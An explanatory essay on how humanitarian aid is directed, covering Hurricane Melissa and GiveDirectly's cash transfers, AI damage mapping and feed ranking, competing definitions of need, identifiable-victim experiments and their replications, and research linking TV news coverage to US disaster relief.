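# Directing attention and aid in crises: need, emotional salience and the AI systems in between

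## How a crisis comes to be seen, ranked and funded

Humanitarian aid is the food, shelter, medical care and cash that governments, charities and private donors send to people in danger from war, disaster or epidemics. There has never been enough for everyone, so somebody has to choose who gets it. Most of the people who choose, whether they are government officials, charity managers or individual donors, are far from the emergency and know of it only through reports. Some reports reach more people and move them more than others do. For instance, psychologists have found that donors tend to give more to one described person than to an anonymous group in the same hardship, which they call the identifiable victim effect.

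Need alone does not determine where aid money goes. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Neglected displacement crises* says that the amount of media coverage is often a poor indicator of where need is greatest, and that agencies find it easier to raise money for the crises that get coverage. Software now also helps determine where attention and money go, by ranking the posts in a news feed, the campaigns on a crowdfunding site and the neighbourhoods on a damage map.

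### One storm, from landfall to payment

Hurricane Melissa struck St. Elizabeth Parish, in south-west Jamaica, on 28 October 2025. It was the first Category 5 storm, the strongest class of hurricane, in Jamaica's records. *How we got $650 to 2,500+ families 14 days after Jamaica’s storm* (2026) reports that the hurricane displaced more than 275,000 people and destroyed over nine in ten homes in parts of the south-west. It was published by GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash straight to poor households, and is detailed enough to trace the charity's response from start to finish.

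People elsewhere can act on a crisis only after it has been reported. NASA noted that Hurricane Melissa knocked out power and communications over wide areas and that debris on major roads isolated several communities. People there had few ways to tell the outside world what had happened, so much of the early information came from satellites and aircraft. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab ran its damage models on such images and issued a map of affected buildings on 31 October, three days after landfall, according to the catalogue entry for the lab's *Hurricane Melissa* (2025). In *Using Technology to Measure Power Outages, Critical Infrastructure Damage After Hurricane Melissa* (2025), the medical charity Direct Relief gave AI-assisted estimates that the storm had damaged up to 76 percent of buildings in the areas it hit, including hospitals and clinics.

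Aid agencies could get the damage maps directly, but the public depended on what editors chose to run and what social networks showed them. The BBC, for example, collected satellite pictures from before and after the storm that showed the damage in Black River, the worst-hit town, and in Montego Bay, according to the Center for Disaster Philanthropy.

Donors then choose what to fund. GiveDirectly posted its appeal on the crowdfunding sites GoFundMe and GlobalGiving. By 22 December, more than 1,400 donors had contributed, according to Asad (2025) in *Hurricane Melissa Impact*. Institutions also gave, including Google's charitable arm, the IKEA Foundation and the Swiss government's aid agency. GiveDirectly's fundraising page, *Donate to Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa*, listed three criteria for choosing where in Jamaica to spend the money: poverty rates, storm damage and low levels of existing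 aid. To judge the damage, staff consulted maps from SKAI, a Google tool that uses satellite images to estimate which buildings a disaster has damaged. The page named five communities, but the programme eventually operated in seven.

Delivery was almost entirely remote. Residents signed up through a web link or a QR code that circulated in their community, received a collection code by text message or WhatsApp, and collected the cash at a Western Union office. The first payments went out on 11 November, two weeks after landfall. About 2,530 people got $650 each, or some $1.6 million in all. The programme was early, but it reached few of the 275,000 people displaced. When GiveDirectly surveyed more than 1,000 recipients in January, 74 percent said they had received no other aid.

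Most of the recipients surveyed also said they knew somebody who seemed eligible and got nothing. The usual reasons were missing documents, limited phone access among older residents, and sign-up links that expired before people had heard of the programme or believed in it. Phone scams are common in Jamaica, and many residents thought the offer was one. The programme's exclusion error, the share of people who should receive aid but do not get it, remains unknown because the survey went only to people the programme had paid.

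The chain runs from an event to a report, a decision about who sees the report, a choice by a donor or official, funding, and delivery. People can be left out at any step. For example, a village hidden by cloud when the satellite passes and a widow without a phone can both go without help.

### Where software ranks and filters

Social media feeds come early in the chain between a crisis and the aid it receives. Many social networks use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by the likes, shares, comments and viewing time the software predicts they will get. An appeal for help therefore competes with everything else on the network. Campaigns on crowdfunding sites compete for attention in a similar way, because only a few fit at the top of a page and visitors will scroll only so far.

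Damage maps affect the supply of reports. After the earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, the UN's Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) circulated an AI-assisted analysis of the destruction, and the charity Caritas Venezuela used it to identify heavily affected areas and set priorities. Ya Libnan's *When disaster strikes, AI helps rescuers find where help is needed most* (2026) reports this, but its source is Microsoft, which made HASTE, the tool that produced the analysis. With HASTE, an operator labels some buildings in the images as damaged or intact, trains a model on those labels for that one disaster, and reviews the model's estimates for the rest of the area. Microsoft's documentation describes the output as preliminary and in need of human checking. An overhead image cannot show whether anyone is alive under a roof, and it cannot show anything through cloud.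 Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that cloud delayed a similar effort over Mandalay after the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025.

Even so, a map of this kind has one clear advantage over a news bulletin. It covers the street that no journalist visited.

Later in the process, targeting models estimate which households or districts are poor or in trouble, using sources such as satellite images and phone records. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) mentions flagging mass displacement from mobile phone data among the uses that aid agencies are considering. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can score a written request for help, or compare two crises and suggest how to split a budget between them. One has to test how much such a score depends on hardship and how much on the way the applicant writes.

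### Four meanings of need

Everyone in this field says that aid should follow need, meaning how badly people lack what they require to survive and recover. That definition is uncontroversial, but need is hard to measure because people use the word for at least four different quantities.

Severity is how badly off each person is, and the number of people is how many are in that condition. Unmet need is the need that remains after the aid others have already given or promised. Marginal benefit is the good that the next dollar spent on this crisis would do, and it depends on costs and access as much as on suffering.

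These can point to different places. Take three invented crises, and suppose for simplicity that aid, once it arrives, removes the danger completely:

| Crisis | Risk of death without aid | People affected | People not yet covered | Cost to reach one person | Deaths averted by the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain camp | 5% | 20,000 | 2,000 | $2,000 | 25 |
| River province | 1% | 500,000 | 25,000 | $50 | 200 |
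| Dry valley | 2% | 60,000 | 60,000 | $400 | 50 |

The last column is the number of people a million dollars reaches, multiplied by the risk each of them faces. The camp ranks first by severity, the province has by far the most people, and the valley has the most people not yet covered. The next million dollars saves the most lives in the province because reaching people there is cheap, even though each person there is in the least danger. But $1.25 million covers everyone left in the province, and after that the valley is the best use of money. A ranking by marginal benefit goes out of date faster than a ranking by severity because marginal benefit changes as the money arrives.

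Real plans mix these quantities. GiveDirectly's rule in Jamaica combined damage and poverty, which relate to severity, with low existing aid, which measures unmet need. After two cyclones in Madagascar in February 2026, the UN Development Programme similarly overlaid the storms' effects with data on where people already had poor housing and few services, reasoning that the same wind does more harm to people with fewer resources (Qehaja, 2026, *Better crisis data, faster recovery*).

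The UN's worldwide plans show the disagreement on a larger scale. For 2027 the UN is asking for $4.6 billion to help some three million Palestinians and $3.3 billion for Sudan, according to Global Issues' *Humanitarians seek $37 billion for aid operations in 2027* (2026). The Palestinian request is about $1,500 a person, against an average of $250 across the whole appeal. Yet the list of people to reach first in 2026 had 20 million in Sudan and three million in the Palestinian territories, according to a summary by Alliance2015, a network of European aid organisations. Sudan therefore ranks far ahead by headcount but behind the Palestinian territories by size of request. Neither ranking measures severity, and a request also reflects prices, access, and how many services the agencies must supply because nobody else does.

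Even careful writers switch from one meaning to another. In *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why*, Lilly and Pearson (2026) write that the UN recently narrowed its plans in order to use scarce money where it can have "the most impact", and in the next sentence that it did so to send the money where "it is needed most". Those are two different places in the table above.

### Salience, objectives and proxies

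Emotional salience is how strongly a case attracts attention and stirs feeling, whatever its scale or severity. The Norwegian Refugee Council's list of things that raise it includes closeness to the audience and a story that fits into a 60-second bulletin. When large numbers of refugees reached Europe in 2015, European media became much more interested in Syria and the other countries they had fled. Salience and need often coincide. Hurricane Melissa was both spectacular and terrible, so donors who responded to the pictures were responding to real need. The difficulty is with crises that are just as bad but make poor pictures.

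An objective is the quantity a system is built or told to maximise. For a feed, it may be predicted engagement; for an aid programme, it may be the number of households paid before a deadline. Nobody can observe need directly from a distance, so any objective that concerns need has to use a proxy, a measurable substitute such as the number of damaged roofs for the number of homeless families.

The share of the UN's yearly appeals that donors fund can mislead as a measure of how well the world is meeting humanitarian need, because it can rise when the UN asks for less. In 2025 donors gave $16.6 billion, or 35 percent of the total requested, according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026), the European Commission's digest of the main annual study of aid funding. Those figures imply a request of about $47 billion. For 2026 the UN asked for only $33 billion,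 and by 7 December donors had met 45 percent of that (roughly $15 billion), as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN appeals for $37 bln for humanitarian aid in 2027* (2026). The share rose mainly because the request shrank, and donors had given less than in 2025, though late contributions may narrow that gap.

The director of ALNAP, the aid-sector research network behind that annual study, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the year's request was back between its 2019 and 2020 levels, even though food insecurity was around twice its 2019 level and displacement was up by about half (UN Transcripts, *Evidence in an Era of Change*, 2026). Lilly and Pearson add a reason. Planners are supposed to set their targets by severity, but in practice they often set them by what they expect donors to give. Comparing funding with targets set this way can't show how far it falls short of need.

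### Impartiality and triage

Under the principle of impartiality, humanitarian agencies should give aid based on need alone. Nationality, religion, politics and how moving a person's story is should not affect who gets help. OCHA bases its 2026 plan on this principle, which it describes as a call to "reach those in most urgent distress first".

The wording favours severity over the other meanings of need. It gives no guidance on cost or on how to weigh a few people in extreme danger against many in somewhat less. It also assumes that somebody knows where the most urgent distress is. In Solidarités International's *Collective NGO statement on release of the 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview*, a group of aid organisations responding to the UN's plan welcomed the effort to identify who was worst off but warned that analysis by severity had reached its limits.

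Triage, a term from battlefield medicine, means deciding whom to help first when one cannot help everyone. Impartiality provides a rule for triage but doesn't make the results less grim. In 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, UN agencies cut food aid to hungry people so that they could keep feeding those who were starving. The cuts followed the rule, but hungry people whose rations stop may be starving a few months later. Considering only the present severity of need can therefore make later need more severe.

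### How much money there is

According to Lilly and Pearson, humanitarian funding peaked in 2022 and had fallen by 30 percent, to $33 billion, by 2025. Most of the drop came in 2025, when the total shrank by a fifth. ALNAP's director said that the United States cut its humanitarian aid by 55 percent that year and Germany by 36 percent, and that the two together accounted for about 90 percent of the money lost. Private giving also fell, from $7.3 billion to $6.8 billion, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Global humanitarian aid falls to decade low as donor funding shrinks*.

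A few government officials can have more influence over funding than large numbers of people moved by a photograph. Media attention doesn't fully determine funding either. In 2025, 95 percent of the money for UN appeals went to long-running crises, which rarely produce news. On average, these crises have had UN response plans for 15 years.

The UN estimates that 234 million people will need help in 2027. The appeal it launched on 7 December 2026 seeks $37 billion for 148 million of them, so even full funding would leave 86 million outside the plan. OCHA counted 31 million people with severe needs who received no aid in 2026 because agencies lacked money and access. Heilprin (2026) reported in *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B* that aid cuts had also put at risk the monitoring systems, assessments and records that agencies use to work out who is worst off.

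## The identifiable victim experiments and their replications

A well-known explanation from psychologists for why donations do not track need starts with a remark by the economist Thomas Schelling. He wrote in 1968 that strangers would swamp the post office with coins for a six-year-old girl who needed an operation, but few would write a check to prevent a barely perceptible rise in deaths from deteriorating hospitals. The girl is an identified victim, while the hospital patients are statistical victims, since some of them will die but nobody can say in advance which. The usual real-life example of an identified victim is Jessica McClure, a toddler who was stuck in a Texas well for 58 hours in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 from the public.

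A girl trapped in a well differs from a statistical victim in several ways at once, and Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) identified four of them in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*. She is vivid, because the public sees her picture and hears from her parents. Her death is certain if nobody acts, whereas statistical deaths are only probable. She is the entire group at risk. And people decide whether to help her after the accident, when questions of blame and responsibility are pressing, rather than before it.

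To separate these, the two researchers wrote pairs of short scenarios that differed in one respect only, and showed them to 127 students and shoppers. In the pair on proportions, for example, a road safety programme would save exactly 25 lives a year, either out of 50,000 traffic deaths across the United States or out of 25 at a single interchange. Most respondents rated the importance of acting in each scenario without seeing the pair together. Their answers came out as follows:

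| Difference between the scenarios | Rated the version closer to an identified victim higher | Rated it lower | Rated both the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vividness | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certainty of death | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Proportion of the group saved | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Deciding after the event | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Only proportion had a strong effect. The effect persisted when other respondents compared the two road programmes side by side. Of these 41 respondents, 21 still preferred the interchange, which shows that many people were willing to endorse that preference explicitly. The preference for preventing deaths that were certain to occur largely disappeared in that comparison. Vividness had no effect, but the test was weak. The vivid version only added that the injured driver was a young secretary on her way to spend the weekend with her parents, and respondents didn't have to give any money.

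Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that proportion was the whole explanation and wanted to test identification on its own. Any detail about a victim, even a first name, may win sympathy for its own sake, so they identified each victim only by a number. In a laboratory game, each student started with $10 in tokens, and half of them then lost it by drawing a card. Those who had kept their money could share it with a student who had lost theirs. Some drew the recipient's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it just afterwards. Nothing else differed. The average gift was $3.42 when the number was drawn before the decision and $2.12 when it was drawn after.

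They then tested the idea with a real charity. At the airport and in shopping centres around Pittsburgh, 234 people earned $5 for a survey and then read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses for poor families. The letter described four families on the waiting list. In one version the charity had already chosen the neediest of them, and in the other it had yet to choose. Neither version identified the family. Readers gave $2.93 on average when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is curious because the neediest family was the same in both versions.

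### Rokia and the famine statistics

The most famous experiments in this field used a charity appeal for Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) approached people on a university campus in Pennsylvania, paid them $5 in one-dollar bills for an unrelated survey, and handed them an envelope with a letter from Save the Children asking for real donations. Some letters gave statistics, including more than three million children short of food in Malawi and 11 million people in need of food aid in Ethiopia. Others carried a photograph of Rokia, said that she was desperately poor and at risk of starving, and promised that any gift would go to her.

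Readers of the statistics gave an average of $1.17, and readers of Rokia's story gave $2.83.

The researchers also tested whether people would correct this tendency after learning about it. Half of the 121 participants first read a short paragraph explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics, with Jessica McClure as the example. Among those who read it, the gap nearly closed because gifts to Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26.

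Perhaps participants had taken the lesson as a hint that giving to Rokia was wrong. To check this, a second experiment told some people that donors give more to individuals and others that donors give less to statistics. The wording made no detectable difference. In a third experiment, with 159 people, the researchers dropped the lesson and printed the famine statistics alongside Rokia's story. The average gift was $2.38 for the story alone, $1.14 for the statistics alone, and $1.43 for both together.

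The statistics may have reminded readers how little $5 could do against a famine. To rule that out, the fourth experiment kept the same appeals and changed what people did before reading them. One group did arithmetic, such as working out how far an object moving at five feet per minute travels in 360 seconds. The other answered questions about feelings, such as what single word described their reaction to "baby". Psychologists call these tasks primes, meaning they are intended to put people into a certain frame of mind. People gave Rokia about $1.19 after the arithmetic and about $2.34 after the questions about feelings. Gifts for the statistical victims were near $1.50 in both groups.

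Every group in that experiment did one of the two priming tasks, so the experiment alone cannot show whether doing arithmetic lowered gifts to Rokia or answering questions about feelings raised them. The earlier experiments suggest that arithmetic lowered them, because people who had done neither task gave her between $2.38 and $2.83. Small and colleagues concluded that sympathy drives gifts to an identified child, that calculation can suppress this sympathy, and that calculation cannot create sympathy when statistics have failed to arouse it.

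Their evidence on sympathy was weaker. In the first experiment they asked people how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt, and the answers did not differ significantly between those who read about Rokia and those who read the statistics. Feelings did predict gifts more closely among people who had read about Rokia without the lesson, which fits the theory but is far from proving it. The two letters also differed in ways other than identification, since they named different countries and only one specified exactly where donors' money would go.

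### One child or eight

Rokia was both identified and alone. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, tested these two features separately. They described either one sick child or a group of eight whose lives depended on an expensive treatment, and either supplied names, ages and photographs or left them out. In their second study, where donations were hypothetical, people offered an average of 53 (in local currency) for a single identified child and 36 for a single unidentified one. For eight children, they offered 30 when the group was identified and 45 when it was not. Identification seemed to increase offers only for a single child. Researchers call this advantage of one identified victim over several the singularity effect.

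It belongs to a wider pattern called compassion fade, in which concern or giving per victim falls as the number of victims rises. If donors valued each life equally and gave $10 to help one child, they would give $80 to help eight. In mild compassion fade, they might give $20, so the total rises but the amount per child drops to $2.50. In severe compassion fade, they might give $5, less than they would give to one child alone. Kogut and Ritov's figures show both patterns. For unidentified children, the total rose from 36 to 45, but the amount per child fell from 36 to less than 6. For identified children, the total fell, and the amount per child dropped from 53 to less than 4.

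The severe pattern, in which compassion falls as the number of victims rises, is the disturbing one for crisis aid because a larger disaster could raise less money than a smaller one. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) reported that the decline may begin with the second endangered life. Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019) pooled 41 studies with 13,259 participants and found that larger groups of victims reduced both people's intention to help and the help they gave.

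Researchers have proposed several causes. One is that a single person is easier to think of as a coherent whole than a crowd, and so holds attention better. Another is that people may turn away from a crowd to protect themselves from more distress than they can bear. Västfjäll and colleagues found support for the first explanation, since describing several victims as a unit reversed the decline. Culture may matter too. *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions* (Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll, 2015) reports that people with a collectivist outlook, who stress their ties to others, were more likely to give similar amounts to one child and to eight.

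The preference for a single victim also depends on whether donors see one appeal or several. In Kogut and Ritov (2005), *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, people gave more to a single child than to a group when they saw only one of the two, but gave similar amounts to each when they saw both. Fewer people donated when they saw both, and the average gift was lower. Visitors to GoFundMe see many campaigns at once, and Meier's *Compassion for all* found that campaigns there for larger groups of victims tended to raise more.

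In unit asking, a fundraiser prompts a comparison by adding one question, asking donors what they would give to help one child before asking what they would give to help all of them. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) tested the technique in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, using an imaginary request for Christmas presents for 20 poor children. People who answered the question about one child offered an average of $90 for the whole group, compared with $47 from those who did not. Ninety dollars is still only $4.50 per child, but the technique raised the total without making the appeal more moving.

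### What happened when others repeated the experiments

The classic experiments were small. Some groups in Kogut and Ritov's second study had fewer than 30 people, and the amounts participants offered varied enormously, so a few large offers could greatly shift a group's average.

*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) recounts a 2016 analysis in which Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments. They found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving more help. That corresponds to a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data) of about 0.10. Gifts in the Rokia experiments typically varied by about $2 around the average, so an effect of this size would be about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 gap in the first Rokia experiment. Lee and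 Feeley concluded that the effect was reliable mainly when the appeal asked for money for a single victim rather than a group, and showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little blame for the situation.

Even 20 cents may be an overestimate. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Maier and colleagues corrected for this when they reanalysed Lee and Feeley's collection, and got a correlation of 0.002, which is practically zero. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The correlation in the collection's largest experiment, which had 12,802 participants, was 0.004.

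Maier and colleagues also reran the Rokia study, using hypothetical donations and an analysis plan they registered before collecting data. They found no effect. The research network FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, lists this as the only recorded attempt to repeat the original and marks it as failed.

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison between one child and eight. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions specified in advance. Participants read about one or eight children who would die unless somebody raised $500,000 for a new drug, and said how much of an imagined $5 they would give. On average, they would give $2.75 to a single child with a name, age and photograph, and $2.85 to a single child without them. For groups of eight, they would give $2.72 with those details and $2.70 without them.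 Kogut and Ritov had found a d of 0.62 for the advantage of a single identified child, and the replication found -0.05.

The photographs could plausibly explain this result. The original researchers had distorted the children's pictures to make them less recognisable, and when they shared them, they advised Majumder and colleagues to use new ones instead. The team used the old pictures anyway, reasoning that critics could otherwise blame a failure on the change. A blurred face may not make a child seem like a particular person, though the same pictures had seemed to work in 2005.

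The use of hypothetical donations is a weaker explanation, because donations were also hypothetical in the study that Majumder and colleagues replicated. Americans answering hypothetical questions online also clearly show other biases. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (Chan and Feldman, 2025), which had a similar sample and some of the same researchers, found a clear preference for helping one's own group (d = 0.52). Majumder and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind, with participants offering less to children described as Russian than to children described as American.

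Their results also bear on the theory that emotion explains the effect. People who felt more distress offered more money, and the link was stronger than in the original study, but the name and photograph did not increase their distress. Across five studies with 7,996 participants, Moche and colleagues found, by contrast, that identifying the victims changed people's feelings but did not raise the sums they offered. In an appeal for childhood cancer care, a letter from the parents of a child who had died drew smaller offers than a plain account of the hospital's work. Asking people to rate their feelings before they decided how much to give did increase the sums, which suggests that feelings can affect giving without a named victim to arouse them.

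The identifiable victim effect has also failed in field experiments with actual money, according to a review led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam and described by Lake (2026) in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*. The same review lists unit asking among the findings that held up.

Some studies also contradict the severe form of compassion fade. Majumder and colleagues list a paper by Hagman and others in which people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and another in which three adults attracted more help than one did. These findings are at odds with the pooled result from Butts and colleagues, which drew on an older literature and may be biased by the same preference for positive findings. The mild form has much stronger support. Hardly anyone gives 20 times as much for 20 children, and the gains from unit asking would be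 hard to explain if people already did.

The large effect in the textbooks is probably wrong, but there may be a small one that depends on conditions. The margin of error in Majumder and colleagues' study reaches a d of 0.13 in favour of the identified child, and the upper limit in Maier and colleagues' study works out at about 0.11, so neither study rules out Lee and Feeley's estimate of 0.10. Their list of favourable conditions is somewhat suspect, though, because they drew it from the same published studies that seem to overstate the effect. These replications varied names and pictures, so they did not test Small and Loewenstein's finding about victims who are already determined but not described.

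Emotional salience may still be important in a real crisis. Each participant in these experiments received one appeal and a reason to read it, but a donor at home may never hear of the larger emergency. The experiments cannot measure how much aid an emergency loses this way.

### Whether favouring identified people is a mistake

Small and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows the correct amount to give to a hungry stranger, so the only error they could identify was inconsistency, not that people gave Rokia too much. Their lesson about the bias removed the inconsistency by reducing donations to Rokia, without increasing donations to anyone else.

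Some philosophers doubt that favoring identifiable victims is an error. The bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" in 1986 for the sense of duty people feel to save an identifiable person in immediate danger, with little regard to cost. For example, people search for a missing sailor even when spending the same money on vaccines would save more lives. Jenni and Loewenstein quote the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who thought that such rescues "defy economic or even risk-minimizing sense". They contrast his view with that of Allan Gibbard, who held that it is immoral not to act when one can save identifiable lives.

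Jenni and Loewenstein thought that whether policy should follow the preference for identified victims depended partly on its cause. If people favour an identified victim because her story is vivid, a policy based on that preference would let media coverage determine who gets aid, which they found hard to defend. The proportion of a group that dies is an unreliable moral reason, because one can define the group as narrowly or broadly as one likes. A disease that kills everyone in the susceptible tenth of a population causes as many deaths as one that kills a tenth of everyone. Still, they allowed that a person might, after careful thought, be more upset by a disease that kills a whole family than by one that kills the same number of people scattered across a country.

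*Identified versus Statistical Lives* (2015), edited by I. Glenn Cohen, Norman Daniels and Nir Eyal, collects arguments for and against the preference for identified victims. In it, Michael Slote bases morality on empathy. He argues that a caring person feels more for somebody in immediate danger, so neglecting that person is worse than neglecting a distant risk. But empathy can also vary with nationality. Majumder and colleagues' participants reported less concern for Russian children than for American ones, and few people would consider that difference morally justified.

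A stronger defence appeals to the claims of individuals. Suppose that a mining company can afford either to save one trapped miner from certain death or to improve the ventilation for 1,000 others, which would cut each one's risk of death by 0.2 percentage points. The ventilation would save two lives on average. But if the company must justify its choice to each person separately, the trapped miner has by far the strongest complaint, because he would lose his life, while each of the others would bear only an extra 1-in-500 risk of death. Johann Frick, another contributor, has defended this kind of reasoning, which belongs to contractualism, a tradition that rejects the idea that many small claims can simply add up to outweigh a large one.

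The standard reply is that anonymous victims are equally real. If the company doesn't improve the ventilation, about two more miners will die, and each will lose as much as the trapped man stood to lose. The company doesn't yet know who they will be, but that doesn't make their deaths matter less. One can also ask the contractualist's question before any accident, when each miner has a 1-in-1,000 chance of needing the rescue and a 2-in-1,000 chance of being saved by the ventilation. Every miner would then choose the ventilation. Defenders of rescue answer that the trapped man no longer faces a gamble, and that a bargain he would have accepted beforehand doesn't settle what others owe him now.

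This dispute matters when the choice is between rescue and prevention, such as digging survivors out after an earthquake or strengthening schools before the next one. It has much less bearing on Rokia's case, because the three million children in Malawi were already short of food when the letters went out. They had names and faces too, though the donors in Pennsylvania did not know them, and many could have made the same complaint as Rokia. An argument from individual claims gives her no priority over a Malawian child who is just as hungry. Anyone defending the larger gifts to Rokia has to appeal to empathy, or to the hope that her picture brings in money that the statistics would not.

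## Television news and American disaster relief

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. It was a month after the Columbine massacre, and American television networks covered the shooting at length. They did not cover the storm, and the US government gave its victims no relief. About a year earlier, another storm in India had killed 250 people and affected 40,000. There was less competing news then, and the networks reported the storm. Two days later, the US ambassador declared it a disaster, which released American aid.

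Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) open *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* with these two storms. The ambassador may have had other reasons for treating them differently, so the two economists also examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. For each disaster, they recorded whether the main American networks covered it on their evening news and whether the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, the part of the US aid agency USAID that usually responded first, provided relief. About a tenth made the news, and about a fifth received relief.

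The study measures whether the United States gave relief at all, not how much it gave. For most of the period, an ambassador's declaration released no more than $25,000 at first, though the office and other American agencies could provide larger sums later.

Drury, Olson and Van Belle had already found in 2005 that each extra story in the New York Times went with about half a million dollars more in American disaster aid, as Scott, Bunce and Wright (2021) recount in *The Influence of News Coverage on Humanitarian Aid*. But worse disasters attract both more reporters and more aid, so coverage and aid would rise together even if no official watched the news. Adjusting for the death toll only partly solves this, because two floods with the same number of deaths can leave survivors in very different conditions. Officials can also influence what journalists cover. Influential politicians had spoken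 out about Somalia before the networks decided to cover it, although people often cite the 1992 American intervention there as a case of television driving foreign policy.

### Busy news days as a natural experiment

Eisensee and Strömberg used two factors that change how much coverage a disaster gets but have nothing to do with how badly its victims need help. Economists call such factors instrumental variables.

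One was the Olympic Games, whose dates organisers fix years in advance. On an average day of the Games, the networks broadcast 3.6 stories about them, which left less time for other news. The other was what they called news pressure, the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast gave to its first three items, which they averaged over the 40 days after each disaster. When a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson on 3 October 1995, the first three items averaged 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour programme, and NBC reported nothing else that night.

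Storms, floods and the Olympics are all seasonal, so the two economists adjusted for the month and year as well as for the country and type of disaster. After these adjustments, neither the Olympics nor news pressure was significantly related to the number of people a disaster killed or affected, but both were related to coverage and relief.

An extra minute of news pressure lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 1.63 percentage points and its chance of relief by 1.19 points. Now suppose that busy news affects relief only by pushing disasters off the air. Out of 10,000 disasters, an extra minute would then cost 163 their coverage, and 119 would lose relief as a result. The estimated effect of coverage on relief is one change divided by the other:

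effect of coverage = change in relief ÷ change in coverage = 1.19 ÷ 1.63 = 0.73

Coverage raised the chance of relief by about 73 percentage points for the disasters that busy news pushed off the air. The same calculation for the Olympics gives 12.32 ÷ 10.79, or 1.14. A probability can't rise by more than 100 points, but this estimate is rough because only 448 of the disasters fell close enough to the Games to count. Eisensee and Strömberg got 0.68 when they combined the two instruments and adjusted for the numbers killed and affected. The margin of error runs from about 0.18 to above 1, so coverage very probably mattered, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

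The figure is surprisingly large. In a simple comparison, disasters on the news were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief than the others, and adjusting for severity reduces the gap to between 13 and 16 points. One would expect a better method to shrink it further.

The explanation is that busy news, such as the Olympics, changes the coverage only of disasters that the networks would report on a slow day and drop on a crowded one. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 would have led the news in any week, and it would have received aid even if it hadn't led the news. A small landslide usually gets neither coverage nor aid. The 0.68 applies only to the disasters whose coverage depends on other news. These were probably borderline cases for the ambassador as well, so a news report could easily tip the decision. On the paper's figures, moving from the quietest news period in the data to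 the busiest would change the coverage of only about 14 disasters in every 100. Across all disasters, the average effect of coverage was unlikely to be above 16 points.

The two economists estimated that a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster during the busiest news periods needed about six times as many as one during the quietest.

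This result assumes that the Olympics and busy news affect relief only through coverage. But a crisis at home could also distract the officials who approve aid, and some Olympics have caused diplomatic trouble. When Eisensee and Strömberg removed the four most political summer Games (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), the link between the Olympics and relief stayed just as strong. They also dropped the busiest third of each year's news, because a scandal might distract officials, while a quiet week is unlikely to prompt them to declare a disaster. The estimate held up at 0.85, although the margin of error was very wide with so much less data. The role of newspapers is harder to rule out. If the Olympics also crowded disasters out of the papers, part of the effect attributed to television would come from the press in general, but the result would still show that news coverage affects relief.

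### Deaths that make the news

News coverage poorly reflected how many survivors needed help. Among disasters with complete records, a tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of coverage by about 14 percentage points and the chance of relief by about 13. A tenfold increase in the number of people injured, homeless or otherwise affected raised the chance of relief by about 9 points but the chance of coverage by only 3. By this measure, officials paid more attention than the networks did to the people aid could still help.

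The type of disaster made a large difference:

| Type of disaster | Average deaths | Share on the network news | Share receiving US relief | Deaths needed to match the coverage of one volcano death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 853 | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 1,522 | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 646 | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 170 | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 249 | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
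| Drought | 18,657 | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 4,293 | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

The study's most quoted finding comes from the last column. Eisensee and Strömberg write in their introduction that a drought must kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that kills one. In their results, however, that figure is for food shortages, and the figure for droughts is about 2,400. Our World in Data's *Not all deaths are equal* (2017), a widely read summary, applies the 40,000 figure to food shortages.

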